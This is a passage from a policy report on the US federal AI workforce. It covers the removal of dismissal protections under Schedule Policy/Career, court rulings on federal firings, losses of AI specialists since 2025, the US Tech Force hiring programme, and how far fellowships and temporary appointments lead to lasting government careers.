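OPM had estimated that the change would affect about 50,000 jobs. Trump moved just under 8,000 into the new category, 97 per cent of them at or above GS-15, the top grade of the ordinary federal pay scale. A senior official said in June that there were no plans to add more, but *Trump strips job protections from 8,000 federal workers* (WXXI News, 2026) reported that the administration had not ruled it out. *Federal job listings provide clues for next set of Schedule P/C conversions* (Wagner, 2026) reports that by August agencies were advertising vacancies as either in the category or planned for it. The category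 can therefore grow through hiring without Trump signing another list.

Officials in these jobs are still chosen on merit, but an agency can dismiss them without the usual procedures, and they cannot appeal to the board. The rule still bans retaliation against whistleblowers and discrimination over political views, but their own agency now enforces those bans instead of the Office of Special Counsel, a separate body that Congress created to investigate such complaints. National Law Review's *The Fox is Now Guarding the Hen House* (2026) objects that the official who judges a complaint may report to the head of the agency accused of retaliation. The article is an opinion piece, but its description of who decides matches the government's own.

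### Which AI jobs lost protection

The White House's *Implementing Schedule Policy/Career in the Excepted Service* (2026) lists the jobs that lost protections against dismissal, identifying each by its title and position description number. One position description can cover several people. Four of those listed are at NIST, all for policy advisers or their supervisors, and none of their titles covers engineers or the people who test models. The list does not show whether any of the four are at CAISI.

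The Bureau of Industry and Security, which would have run the reporting that Biden's AI order required of companies, has more than 25 position descriptions on the list, including export policy analysts, senior advisers and a director of technology. Many of these officials work on exports other than AI chips. But an official who helps decide which countries can buy AI chips is more likely to have lost protection from dismissal than one who measures what a model can do.

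The list also includes the chief data and AI officer of the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, which regulates derivatives markets, and two jobs in Pentagon AI offices. FedScoop's *Nearly 8,000 federal positions lose workforce protections under Trump order* reports that several chief information officers and their deputies are on it too. So some AI officials whose posts survived the revocation of Biden's order now have less protection from dismissal.

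The change also affects people hired under Trump. If the next president keeps the category, they could dismiss a policy adviser hired in 2027 as easily as Trump can dismiss one hired under Biden.

### What the courts have decided

Agencies have dismissed more than 25,000 probationary employees since Trump's return, according to CBS News' *Trump's firings of federal officials set stage for next test of presidential power*. In March 2025 William Alsup, a federal judge in California, ordered six departments to rehire theirs because the Office of Personnel Management (OPM) had probably directed the dismissals without authority. The Supreme Court suspended his order in April, finding that the nonprofits in the case had not shown a right to sue. In September Alsup ruled that OPM had broken the law. He did not order agencies to rehire the employees, many of whom had found other jobs, but he required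 agencies to correct records that gave poor performance as the reason for dismissal.

A judge in Maryland had ordered a wider group of agencies, including the Commerce Department, to reinstate their probationary employees. An appeals court threw out that order in September 2025 because the states that brought the case also lacked the right to sue. Probationary employees who lost their jobs in early 2025 therefore got some vindication, and some were reinstated for a few weeks, but neither case produced a lasting order to put them back to work.

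Unions have done better against mass cuts, though not at first. In July 2025 the Supreme Court let agencies go ahead with planned reductions while a lawsuit continued, without ruling on whether any particular plan was legal. During the government shutdown that autumn, seven agencies, including Commerce, sent layoff notices to about 4,200 employees. A federal judge blocked those cuts and the workers who had already left got their jobs back, according to Common Dreams' *'Working People Won'*. In a September 2026 settlement, the administration agreed to withdraw its guidance authorising layoffs during shutdowns and to give unions 30 days' notice if an agency wants to permit them again.

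That same month Judge Susan Illston ruled that a plan to halve the staff of the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) was unlawful. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Federal judge rules Trump administration plan for 50% FEMA staffing cuts was unlawful* (2026), Congress had passed rules after Hurricane Katrina that left staffing decisions to FEMA and barred its parent department from substantially reducing FEMA's functions. Illston left the two sides to agree on a remedy, and the department had never fully carried out the plan. Her reasoning would not help CAISI, because it relied on a law written to protect FEMA and Congress has passed no such law for CAISI.

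The dispute over the president's power to dismiss officials could affect far more people. On 29 June 2026, the Supreme Court ruled six to three in Trump v. Slaughter that Congress cannot protect the heads of agencies that exercise executive power from dismissal, according to Sidley's *The End of the Independent Agency* (2026). The case concerned a member of the Federal Trade Commission, and the ruling did not decide what happens to lower-ranking officials.

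President Trump has dismissed hundreds of federal employees by citing Article II of the Constitution, which gives the president executive power, instead of following civil service law. Two of them, immigration judges Megan Jackler and Brandon Jaroch, lost their jobs in February 2025. In March 2026 the Merit Systems Protection Board ruled against them, finding that Congress could not restrict the president's power to remove them. In June the full bench of the Federal Circuit, the appeals court that reviews the board's decisions, agreed to hear their case without the usual three-judge panel hearing it first. CBS News expected arguments in the autumn and a further appeal to the Supreme Court.

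On 26 October a federal judge in New York, Jesse Furman, reached the opposite conclusion from the board in the case of Maurene Comey, a career prosecutor. He found that her dismissal had violated the Civil Service Reform Act and awarded her back pay, according to CBS News' *Maurene Comey, James Comey's daughter, was unlawfully fired, judge rules*. In his view Slaughter did not apply to "inferior officers", who exercise government authority under a superior's supervision. The Justice Department said it would appeal, according to The Pulse of NH's *Judge rules Trump DOJ 'unlawfully' fired Maurene Comey*. In early December another judge allowed an immigration judge's challenge to being fired to go ahead, according to Wagner (2026), *Judge allows challenge to Trump administration's Article II firing of immigration judge*.

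Most NIST engineers are probably not officers, because they test and advise without exercising legal authority over anyone. The dismissal power the president claims therefore applies less clearly to them than to prosecutors or immigration judges. But Nathaniel Zelinsky, a lawyer for Jackler and Jaroch, told CBS News that the government's argument could let the president dismiss every civil servant at will. He has an obvious interest in describing it that way, but little in the board's March ruling would prevent the argument from being extended to ordinary employees.

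The board that hears dismissed officials' appeals has also become a weaker safeguard, partly because the president can now dismiss its members too. It had too few members to decide cases for much of 2025, after Trump dismissed one of them. In December an appeals court ruled that he could, according to The New Republic's *Trump Judges Rule He Can Fire Whoever He Wants*, and the Supreme Court declined to hear her case the day after it decided Slaughter. Moynihan's *Politicization in the shadow of the shadow docket* discusses a New York Times report that a White House aide told the board's acting head, who was hoping for the permanent job, to follow the administration's view of presidential power. Moynihan is a sharp critic of the administration, and the report relied on people with knowledge of the process.

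Comey avoided this problem by suing directly in federal court. The Justice Department argued that she had to go to the board first, but Furman disagreed because the department had based her dismissal on the Constitution, not on civil service law. If higher courts accept that reasoning, officials who receive similar letters will be able to do the same. Officials dismissed under the ordinary rules would still have to start with the board.

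### Should officials be easier to dismiss?

Supporters of easier dismissal argue that an official who can frustrate the president's policies without losing the job is accountable to nobody the voters chose. Chief Justice John Roberts made this argument in Slaughter, writing that removable subordinates remain "accountable to the President, and the President to the people" (quoted by Texas Standard). The government also argued, in OPM's *Improving Performance, Accountability and Responsiveness in the Civil Service* (2025), that many career employees use their positions to advance their own political preferences.

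Surveys suggest that dismissal is difficult. According to Trump's June order, barely two fifths of federal supervisors believe they could remove a subordinate for serious misconduct, and only a quarter believe they could remove a seriously poor performer. These figures support faster procedures, but they are little evidence of whether officials resist elected leaders. An agency could also speed up dismissals without removing the right to appeal.

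Better evidence on political disagreement comes from *Ideology and Performance in Public Organizations* (2023), in which Jörg Spenkuch, Edoardo Teso and Guo Xu matched federal personnel records with voter registrations. They compared the same procurement officers, who manage government contracts, under presidents of different parties. When the president was from the opposing party, cost overruns on an officer's contracts were about 8 per cent higher than the average overrun. The researchers thought the likely cause was low morale rather than deliberate resistance, and the threat of dismissal might not improve morale.

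Defenders of tenure point out that presidents used to give government jobs to supporters, which led to corruption and incompetence. Congress began to protect civil servants after a disappointed jobseeker shot President James Garfield in 1881. Defenders also argue that officials need job security to report waste or give unwelcome advice. Everett Kelley, president of the largest federal employees' union, told FedScoop that workers who once felt able to report abuses would now fear for their jobs. OPM's director, Scott Kupor, answered that there would be no loyalty tests and that whistleblower protections would remain.

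David Lewis tested part of this argument in *Testing Pendleton's Premise* (2007), using the grades that George W. Bush's administration gave to federal programmes. Programmes run by political appointees got lower grades than those run by career officials, who tended to have more experience in the bureau and to stay longer. The finding supports keeping experienced managers, but it applies only partly to Schedule Policy/Career, because agencies still hire for those jobs on merit. If dismissals became common after each election, the jobs would become more like political appointments.

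Tenure does not keep everyone in place either. In *Elections, Ideology, and Turnover in the US Federal Government* (2021), Alexander Bolton, John de Figueiredo and David Lewis used federal personnel data from 1988 to 2011 and found that senior career officials became more likely to leave after a new president took office, especially if their agency's outlook was far from the president's. These officials had full protection, so weaker protection would probably add to these departures.

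In AI offices, the case for protecting officials from dismissal depends largely on whether they establish facts or choose policy. An engineer who tests whether a model can break into a computer network should be able to report the result without worrying about whether the White House likes it, because the result does not depend on who won the election. Whether the government delays that model's release is a political choice, and people who support AI safety have no better claim than anyone else to make it against the wishes of elected leaders. Trump's list roughly follows this distinction at NIST, where it covers policy advisers and leaves out engineers. But policy advisers often have to tell political leaders what the engineers found, and they can now lose their jobs for doing so, with no outside body to hear an appeal.

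## How many AI staff did the US government lose, and can it replace them?

Nobody has an exact count of the AI specialists who left the US government after Trump's return, because federal personnel records do not identify them. The best estimate comes from a recruiter who helped hire about 250 AI specialists under Biden and thought in spring 2025 that about a tenth of them remained. The administration has since brought in about 500 early-career engineers, so it can recruit many technical staff. Trump's science adviser says people who can test advanced models are harder to get.

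### The hiring drive of 2023 and 2024

Biden's AI order set up a task force to bring AI specialists into government, a campaign the White House called the National AI Talent Surge. Agencies hired more than 150 people in the first five months, and special technology programmes added 22, according to the AI and Tech Talent Task Force's *Increasing AI Capacity Across the Federal Government* (2024). By November 2024 the total was over 250, according to OPM (2024). Agencies had planned to add more than 500 others by September 2025, not counting the Pentagon, which had much larger plans.

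The early figures came from the agencies themselves and covered "AI-enabling" roles as well as AI ones, so they could include product managers, civil rights lawyers and technical recruiters alongside data scientists. The Department of Homeland Security was hiring 50 technologists for an "AI Corps" to work on air travel, border security and cyber defence. Other recruits used AI to shorten Social Security waiting times or help veterans track their medical care, according to Bennett's Time article, *Trump Pushes Out AI Experts Hired By Biden*. Most of this work had little to do with the dangers of advanced models. For AI safety, the hiring drive mattered mainly because it gave agencies more people who understood the technology.

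OPM gave agencies direct-hire authority for computer scientists, data scientists and a few similar jobs, which let them skip the usual rating and ranking of candidates. About 30 per cent of the AI vacancies advertised by April 2024 used it. OPM also let agencies make temporary appointments of up to four years in the excepted service to help carry out Biden's order. Among the special programmes, the Presidential Innovation Fellows brought senior people into an agency for a year, while the US Digital Corps took people early in their careers for two years and then moved them into permanent jobs.

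### Counting the losses

The Office of Personnel Management sorts federal employees by occupation but has no category for AI. Nextgov/FCW's *Agencies lost around 20,000 tech workers last year* (2026) used the official data to count departures from five technical fields, including data science and computer engineering. The count includes people who ran telephone systems and never worked on AI, and leaves out policy analysts and lawyers who did, so the number of AI staff who left could be higher or lower.

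| Group | Left in 2025 | Resigned under the government's offer | Dismissed or laid off |
|---|---|---|---|
| All staff at 22 large agencies | 378,000 | 129,000 | 6,700 probationers dismissed, 6,300 people laid off, and 40,000 removed for other reasons or at the end of a temporary job |
| Technology and data staff | 19,519 | Not counted separately | About 450 laid off |
| NIST | More than 700 | About 80 | 73 probationers dismissed in March, none laid off |
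| IRS research staff who worked on AI | 63 | Not known | Not known |
| Recruits from the AI hiring drive | About 225, on one estimate | Not known | Not known |

The first row comes from the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits agencies for Congress. In GAO's *Federal Agency Workforce Changes* (2026), formal layoffs and dismissals of probationary staff together account for less than 4 per cent of departures. About a third of those who left had accepted "deferred resignation", under which the government kept paying people who agreed to resign, usually until the end of September 2025. The government warned staff in the offer email that their jobs might not be safe. Many who left told Nextgov/FCW that they had not done so voluntarily, because they faced a layoff threat or a toxic workplace.

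A large share of the departures would have happened anyway. The Pew Research Center (2026) counted 348,219 people who left federal jobs in 2025, 80.8 per cent more than in 2024. That implies about 193,000 departures in 2024, more than half the 2025 figure. In a normal year, agencies replace the people who leave, but Trump froze most hiring in January 2025, and the number of new employees fell by 55.6 per cent that year. Agencies hired about 2,300 people in the five technical fields while losing 19,519. A small AI team under a hiring freeze can therefore shrink steadily even without dismissals.

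The 73 probationary staff NIST dismissed in March 2025 were only about a tenth of the people who left the agency that year. *Federal Science Workforce Declines Sharply Under Trump* (Zhang, 2026) reports that NIST shrank by 17 per cent. Most of those who left seem to have retired, resigned without taking the deferred resignation offer or reached the end of an appointment, although Zhang warns that the data may have missed some deferred resignations. The totals do not show how many of the people who left would have stayed under another president.

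NIST's Information Technology Laboratory, which does AI work outside CAISI, lost about 89 people, almost a quarter of its staff, leaving 289. Its director, Kevin Stine, said the cuts had forced it to focus on fewer subjects, giving priority to critical emerging technologies and the administration's priorities, according to CyberScoop's *NIST officials detail impact of staff cuts on encryption and other priorities* (2026). AI work may therefore have suffered less than the laboratory's other work. NIST still lost experience that hiring cannot quickly restore. Cybersecurity Dive reported that several senior members of the laboratory's Computer Security Division left in 2025, including the head of one of its research groups.

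The Internal Revenue Service (IRS) figure is one of the few official counts of AI staff, and it includes people who worked on AI only part of the time. The agency rehired some of the probationary employees it had dismissed, but officials told GAO that it had moved many of them, and other AI staff, to different work, according to FedScoop. The government's data would count those employees as retained even though they no longer worked on their AI projects.

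The estimate that the hiring drive lost nine in ten of its recruits comes from Angelica Quirarte, the recruiter, who resigned 23 days into Trump's term. She knew the recruits, but her figure doesn't come from a published record, and it implies that only 25 or so stayed, which may be too low. The Digital Corps, which takes fellows for two years, planned to hire 52 people for AI-related roles in the summer of 2024. *U.S. Digital Corps graduates largest class of fellows yet* (Robles, 2026) reports that its largest class so far graduated in July 2026. If half of those 52 people stayed to the end, they alone would account for the 25. Several other former officials also told Bennett that most of the recruits had gone, so a heavy loss is well supported, even if a loss of nine in ten is not.

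### 18F and the US Digital Service

The General Services Administration (GSA) closed 18F, a team of about 90 people that built software for other agencies and had helped the IRS create a free tax-filing service. Staff learned of the closure from an email sent at 1am on a Saturday, according to Nextgov/FCW's *GSA eliminates 18F* (2025). The email called 18F "non-critical" and cited Trump's order on cutting the workforce and an instruction to end non-essential consulting, according to Federal News Network's *After rocky history, GSA shuts down 18F office* (2025).

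The speed caused mistakes. GSA put one probationer on leave as part of the layoff shortly after withdrawing the same person's dismissal, FedScoop found. A former member of the team said the notices listed the wrong tenure groups, which help decide who must leave first. In May 2025, 80 former employees appealed to the Merit Systems Protection Board, arguing that Elon Musk's Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE) had unlawfully targeted them and that GSA had broken the layoff rules (Heckman, 2025, *GSA shutting down 18F was 'retaliation' by DOGE*).

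The administration turned the US Digital Service, which had more than 200 technologists and support staff in the president's office, into the US DOGE Service and made it part of Musk's cost-cutting campaign. Bennett reports that some AI specialists lost their jobs in the takeover but does not say how many. The Digital Service did not exist mainly to work on AI, but it had helped Homeland Security set up three trials of generative AI and helped the Department of Veterans Affairs hire AI staff. After the conversion, other agencies lost much of the help they had been getting from it.

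### Why were the new AI staff so exposed?

Many of the government's AI staff had started recently. About a quarter of all federal job listings that specified AI skills dated from 2024 or later, according to the think tank Brookings. As a result, many of the people hired were still on probation in February 2025 and had little legal protection against dismissal. But probation explains only part of the loss. Across 11 agencies, 19 per cent of probationers left during 2025, compared with 15 per cent of all staff, according to GAO's *Federal Workforce* (2026), and nearly four fifths of the probationers who left resigned or retired. The gap was wider at the Commerce Department, where 28 per cent of probationers left, compared with 21 per cent of all staff.

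Probation also doesn't explain all the losses. At least 172 of the 250 or so recruits had joined by the end of March 2024, so some of those in the competitive service would have finished a one-year probation before the mass dismissals began. The temporary appointments probably mattered more. Agencies had made them to carry out Biden's order, and once Trump revoked it, a manager could easily argue that the jobs no longer had a purpose. Former officials told Bennett that Musk's team dismissed many "term" hires along with the probationers.

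The end of remote work may have pushed out others. Under Biden, OPM had advised agencies to offer remote work to compete for AI specialists. Trump ordered federal employees back to the office at the start of his second term, so anyone who had taken a job far from their agency's building had to move or leave. The number of AI staff who left for this reason is unknown.

Some of the recruits also worked in units that existed only because a president or an agency head wanted them. The task force recognised this risk in April 2024, when it recommended making the Digital Corps and similar programmes permanent. The Digital Corps survived long enough for its fellows to graduate, but as of May 2026 it had not taken a new class since Trump returned to office.

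The exemptions did not name AI work. According to GAO, the hiring freeze exempted areas including immigration enforcement, national security and public safety. Agency heads could also exempt jobs needed for national security from Trump's stricter probation rules. Agencies could have used these provisions for staff who test AI models for cyber or biological risks, but there is no public count of how often they did. Agencies also cancelled some deferred resignations to avoid critical vacancies. Political priorities affected which agencies lost the most staff: the Department of Homeland Security shrank by less than 1 per cent in 2025, while GSA, home of 18F, shrank by 37 per cent.

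### What the US Tech Force has replaced

In December 2025 the administration announced the US Tech Force, which was to hire 1,000 technologists, mostly early in their careers, for two years each. OPM tests candidates centrally and sends lists of them to agencies. OPM's director, Scott Kupor, said the first group might be in place by the end of March 2026. Only 10 people had started by late May, though agencies had selected another 170 to 190, according to Nextgov/FCW's *Tech Force set out to hire 1,000 technologists last year* (2026). The number who had started rose to about 60 in June and about 500 in mid-November, according to FedScoop's *Scott Kupor says OPM has 500 Tech Force engineers*.

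That is half the target, but about twice what Biden's drive achieved in its first year. The comparison overstates Tech Force's AI hiring a little, because its recruits include general software and data engineers. Some will work on detecting health insurance fraud and others on modernising housing systems. The government has not said how many Tech Force members work on AI, let alone on its risks. OPM has told agencies to include AI jobs in their staffing plans for the 2027 fiscal year, according to MeriTalk's *OPM Tells Agencies to Prioritize Tech Talent in FY 2027 Hiring Plans*.

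Tech Force has had plenty of candidates, with 6,000 applications by early 2026, and in June OPM had 1,829 screened technology candidates from Tech Force and other schemes ready for agencies to hire, according to Kupor (2026), in *Current OPM Cross-Government Hiring Actions*. The delays came afterwards, from background checks, slow onboarding, and personnel offices that were unsure which rules applied. Jennifer Anastasoff, who runs the Tech Talent Project, a group that helps governments recruit technologists, proposes that agencies test whether they could hire an interested candidate within two months. Good candidates often take another job while they wait, she said in MeriTalk's *Experts Urge Faster Hiring and Stronger Support for Government Tech Talent*.

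Tech Force has done little to bring back the people who left. Laid-off federal employees normally get priority for other government jobs they are qualified for, but not for Tech Force, because OPM uses a hiring authority exempt from that rule. Critics doubt that the new hires are equivalent to those who left. Max Stier, head of the Partnership for Public Service, told Nextgov/FCW he feared the administration would replace nonpartisan experts with loyalists. OPM says it chooses candidates by testing their skills, and there is no public evidence yet on whether politics has affected the selection.

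### Pay and the people CAISI needs

Tech Force pays between $150,000 and $200,000, while the Digital Corps started its fellows in Washington at $86,000. Tech Force recruits enter at GS-14, one of the highest grades on the ordinary pay scale, although a person familiar with the programme told Nextgov/FCW that the applicants lacked the experience usually expected at that grade. This shows that the administration can raise pay for junior engineers without waiting for Congress.

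Experienced people cost more, and technology companies usually pay them partly in shares. Tech Force therefore lets managers take unpaid leave from their companies and keep shares they have earned but do not yet fully own. This worries ethics specialists, because an official could hold a stake in a company that the government buys from or oversees. According to OPM, the programme's partners include OpenAI and xAI, whose models CAISI tests. The first such manager was due to work at OPM, according to FedScoop's *Tech Force director says roughly 200 have been hired through the program* (2026), so there is no clear sign that the conflict has reached AI testing.

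Recruiting is harder for CAISI than for most agencies because AI companies want the same people. In July 2026 Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, told a House committee that CAISI needed more resources to attract talented people for "tours of duty", or limited periods in government, and that such experts could easily earn more in the private sector (FedScoop, *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*). Even if CAISI spent its whole $10 million appropriation on salaries at the top Tech Force rate, it could employ only 50 people, with nothing left for computing power or other expenses.

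Short tours would bring in people who know how the latest models work, and someone who plans to return to industry may not mind the lack of job security. But CAISI would have to keep recruiting replacements. The White House made recruiting harder when it pushed out Collin Burns, reportedly over his earlier job at Anthropic. Other researchers at AI companies now have reason to wonder whether their work there will count against them.

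### How long does it take to rebuild a team?

GSA closed 18F overnight, almost 11 years after it began. According to Bloomberg Government's *Trump Team Plans Mass Firings at Key Agency for AI and Chips* (2025), NIST told some probationary employees on 19 February 2025 that they would lose their jobs. The dismissals came 12 days later. Most recruits from Biden's hiring drive had reportedly gone by late April, about three months after Trump took office. Hiring them had taken about a year, even with direct-hire authority and a surge of applications. Tech Force took five months to put its first 10 people to work and 11 months to reach 500.

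These figures cover only the time it takes to fill jobs. New staff then have to learn how the agency works, and testers of dangerous capabilities may also need security clearances. Losing staff does not always mean that less work gets done, however. NIST's programme for checking encryption products cut its backlog from nearly two years in 2020 to about six months by early 2026. But its manager, David Hawes, told CyberScoop that this happened "in spite of the loss" and that the backlog would be shorter if the staff had stayed.

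The Tech Force members who started in the second half of 2026 will finish their two years in the second half of 2028, just before the next presidential term begins. A House bill introduced in November 2026 would give them a quicker route to permanent jobs, according to *Federal tech fellows would get an expedited path to permanent jobs* (Newhouse, 2026). Unless it becomes law or the government does another large round of hiring, many of these engineers' positions could be vacant when the next president takes office.

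## Do fellowships and temporary appointments give lasting influence?

A fellowship rarely gives lasting influence by itself, because it usually ends within two years and the host can end it sooner. But it often leads to a longer career in government. In 2025 Trump abolished one large fellowship programme and his administration dismissed people from another, while placements in Congress continued. By mid-2026 federal agencies were taking on temporary AI experts again.

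### How the routes work

The routes into temporary government work differ mainly in who pays the newcomer and who can send them home.

| Route | Legal basis | Usual length | Who pays | Who can end it early |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intergovernmental Personnel Act assignment | The 1970 act | Up to two years, and two more by extension | The home employer, the agency or both | The agency or the home employer |
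| Horizon fellowship | Private programme that relies on the 1970 act in agencies | Up to two years | Horizon | The host or Horizon |
| TechCongress fellowship | Private programme under Congress's own rules | About a year | TechCongress | The congressional office or TechCongress |
| AAAS science fellowship | Private programme with agreements between AAAS and its hosts | One year, often renewable in agencies | Societies and foundations for Congress, mostly the host agency elsewhere | The host or AAAS |
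| Presidential Innovation Fellows | Obama's 2015 order, then a 2017 law | One year, renewable | The federal government | The federal government |
| Presidential Management Fellows (closed in 2025) | Executive orders only | Two years | The host agency | The agency, or the president for the whole programme |
| UK fixed-term technical post | Exceptions to open competition, and ordinary employment law | Often up to two years | The department | The department |
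| UK secondment | Agreement between the department and the home employer | Often up to two years | The home employer, which the department usually reimburses | Either organisation |

The Intergovernmental Personnel Act lets federal agencies borrow staff from universities, state governments and some nonprofits. The borrowed expert normally has a job to go back to, and the two organisations agree who covers the salary. Jason Matheny founded the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a technology think tank at Georgetown University. While working in Biden's White House, he used the act to bring in Ben Buchanan, a senior member of CSET's staff, to work on AI policy. Georgetown kept paying Buchanan and the government repaid it each month, according to the Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (2026).

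The Horizon Institute for Public Service, a nonprofit founded in 2022, pays specialists in AI and biotechnology to work in agencies, congressional offices and think tanks. Binghamton University's *Apply for the Horizons Fellowship and Launch your Tech Career* (2026), which reproduces Horizon's description, lists salaries of $78,000 for junior fellows, $130,000 for fellows and at least $190,000 for senior fellows. Fellows train part-time for about three months and choose which hosts to approach, though junior fellows can go only to think tanks. Once they start, the host directs their work.

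TechCongress places technologists only in Congress. The American Association for the Advancement of Science (AAAS) runs a much older programme, which began with seven fellows on Capitol Hill in 1973 and now sends most of its fellows to agencies. It takes experienced engineers and scientists with doctorates.

The General Services Administration (GSA) employs experienced technologists as Presidential Innovation Fellows and lends them to other agencies. The Presidential Management Fellows programme prepared people with advanced degrees to become managers, and an agency could then give them a permanent job without holding another competition.

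UK AISI hires some technical staff, such as its head of testing, for fixed terms. British employment law, unlike the American rules, treats the expiry of such a contract as a dismissal, which an employee with two years' service (six months from January 2027) can challenge as unfair. This probably saves few jobs, since a department can defend itself by showing that it no longer needs the post. No public count exists of how many of UK AISI's fixed-term staff or secondees stay in government, so the evidence on whether temporary staff stay comes from the United States.

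### How many fellows stay in government?

The Horizon Institute for Public Service has placed more than 80 fellows since 2022 and was adding 35 in 2026, according to its *Senior Program Associate, Accelerator Fellowship*. Horizon also reports that over 90 per cent of its alumni moved into full-time roles in "policy and government". That phrase includes think tanks, so the share who became officials must be lower, perhaps much lower.

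TechCongress had placed 130 fellows by December 2025, and 35 of them, just over a quarter, had become congressional staff, according to its *From Fellows to Staffers* (2025). The 35 appears to be a running total, because TechCongress added five new hires to an earlier 30 without subtracting anyone who had left, so the number still working in Congress is probably smaller. TechCongress also reports that more than two thirds of its fellows stay in the public sector.

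Supporters of the Presidential Management Fellows program claimed in a *Congressional Letter* that 87 per cent of fellows took a permanent or term post in government after their two-year fellowships.

None of these figures shows how much difference a fellowship made, because the programmes choose people who already want to work in government, and many of them would have found a way in anyway. Linos, Sciepura and Wall (2025), in *Getting Your Foot in the Door*, dealt with this by comparing fellows with finalists who did not get a placement. They used online career profiles to follow 2,141 people from four American programmes, including the Presidential Management Fellows.

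In the year after the fellowship, fellows were 30 percentage points more likely than finalists to hold a government job. The gap then narrowed, but Linos and her colleagues could still detect it eight years after the fellowship began. Among the finalists, 57 per cent worked in government at some point after the fellowship period. So even if nearly all of a programme's alumni go into government, some would have done so without it.

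Even this comparison may overstate the effect. Linos and her colleagues measured how each group's employment changed over time, which removes fixed differences between fellows and finalists but not every kind of selection. A finalist who found a better job elsewhere might have dropped out before placement, and the selectors may have spotted who was most committed to public service. The programmes also recruited future managers, lawyers and child welfare staff, who have fewer well-paid alternatives than AI researchers.

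Technologists seem to leave sooner. FedManager's *New Report Explores Early Innovation Fellowship Programs and Government Employment Outcomes* describes a study by Sarah Schacht of fellows from 2011 to 2019 in three programmes that brought technologists into government. Only 76 of the 438 fellows, or 17 per cent, were still in government two jobs after the fellowship, and the figure for the Presidential Innovation Fellows was 20 per cent. About a fifth of all the fellows became government vendors within two years. Schacht relied on sources such as LinkedIn, could not trace some people, and had no comparison group. Her measure is stricter than counting where people go straight after a fellowship, but it is closer to showing whether they are still in government years later.

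Schacht suggested that many fellows treated the programme as a career break, and that those who wanted to stay began looking for jobs too late. She advised them to start six to eight months before the fellowship ends. In a one-year fellowship, that means starting four to six months in, when fellows are still learning how the agency works.

High pay could make fellows less likely to stay in government. In 2023 Horizon's director told The Chronicle of Philanthropy, in *Can a Nonprofit Help Lawmakers Understand A.I.?*, that it was unwise to pay so much that a programme attracted people who would not accept government salaries afterwards. In July 2026 Horizon was recruiting for an AI Rapid Response Fellowship that pays $170,000 to $200,000 or more, and at least $250,000 for senior fellows, according to Ogar's *Horizon Institute for Public Service AI Rapid Response Fellowship 2026 (Funded)* (2026).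 The ordinary federal pay scale ends just below $200,000. Horizon designed this fellowship for experienced people who can be useful immediately, so it may have accepted that fewer of them will stay.

### What happened to placements in agencies?

On 19 February 2025 Trump ended the Presidential Management Fellows programme, which had existed since 1978. He could do this by executive order because Congress had never written the programme into law. Agencies dismissed hundreds of fellows or put them on leave, according to WABE's *Young people who aspired to government service dismayed by Trump*. Supporters cited the programme's strong retention record, but this did not keep the programme open and may not have helped at all with a president who was trying to shrink the workforce.

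The Presidential Innovation Fellows programme was backed by law, but that month's dismissals of probationary and short-term staff still included some fellows. The programme survived, and FedScoop's *GSA announces a fresh cohort of Presidential Innovation Fellows* reports that 17 new fellows joined ten agencies in 2026, two of them at NIST. By comparison, 21 fellows joined 14 agencies in March 2024, and GSA added a second class that year to work only on AI in support of Biden's order.

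The programme's purpose changed along with its people. In 2024, GSA's *New cohorts of Presidential Innovation Fellows will focus on high-impact priorities, AI* included cutting greenhouse gas emissions among its examples of the fellows' work. In 2026, GSA's administrator presented the new class as part of "President Trump's mandate" on technology hiring. GSA's announcement of that class does not make clear whether either fellow at NIST works on AI.

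The National Science Foundation has long borrowed academics for a few years at a time to help run its grants. These "rotators" made up 45 per cent of the 204 scientists and engineers with doctorates who left the foundation in 2025, according to Ground News' *10,000+ STEM Ph.D.s Exit Federal Agencies in 2025*. The foundation eliminated three quarters of their posts.

The AAAS fellowship program also shrank, from more than 250 fellows a year (AAAS, *Who We Are*) to 148 for 2025–26. Of those, 102 went to the executive branch, 38 to Congress and the rest elsewhere (AAAS, *2025 STPF fellowship template media release*, 2026). Congress has usually taken only a few dozen fellows, so most of the drop was probably in agencies. Six of the 148 joined a new pilot that places scientists outside the federal government, in nonprofits, companies and think tanks.

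These cases support the claim that influence from short appointments is easy to lose, but permanent staff who had only just started were also vulnerable in early 2025. The length of an appointment mattered less than whether the administration wanted the programme. The US Digital Corps, for example, kept its Biden-era class to the end of its term, and *Celebrating Largest Ever Digital Corps Graduating Cohort* (Kuang, July 2026) quotes a Trump-era official praising fellows who work across agencies.

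Regardless of politics, a short term has the drawback that an agency can decline to renew a fellow without giving a reason, and outsiders will rarely notice.

A temporary appointment can still lead to a major policy. Semafor called Buchanan, who had joined the White House on loan from Georgetown, one of the main architects of Biden's restrictions on chip exports to China. Trump's officials later abandoned the AI diffusion rule, the broadest of those restrictions, and a career official who had drafted it could not have prevented that either.

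By 2026, new models with serious cyber capabilities had exposed a shortage of staff in the administration who understood them, and Horizon set up the AI Rapid Response Fellowship to send experienced people to executive offices as soon as possible. The Horizon Institute for Public Service's *AI Innovation Security Policy Workshop* (2026) reports that people who attended the previous year's workshop now work at or are affiliated with the White House science office and CAISI. They attended for only three days, so Horizon cannot claim to have placed them, but their presence shows that a connection to Horizon did not shut people out of Trump's government.

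### Are fellows in Congress safer?

The president cannot dismiss congressional fellows. Each member or committee chooses its own, which made 2025 much less disruptive for fellows in Congress than for those in the agencies. TechCongress placed 15 new fellows in 2026, according to its *Where They're Serving*. Six of the 38 AAAS fellows in Congress were in a special AI group.

Both parties take fellows, and a programme with hosts in both is unlikely to lose them all in one election. The Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence* counted nine Horizon fellows in Republican congressional offices and six in Democratic ones. Of the five TechCongress fellows who became staff in 2025, two joined Republican members' offices, one joined a Democrat's and two joined committees.

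Individual fellows and staff have less protection than the programme does. Each job depends on one member, who may retire or lose an election. Two of the five new staff members went to work for Senator Cynthia Lummis and Representative Jan Schakowsky, who both decided not to run in 2026. Both offices close in January 2027, little more than a year after TechCongress announced the hires. When a chamber changes hands, the party that loses control also has to cut its committee staff. Former fellows can often find another office on Capitol Hill, but they may not keep the same subject.

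Fellows in Congress are less exposed to presidential transitions, but this is mostly untrue of congressional elections, which happen every two years.

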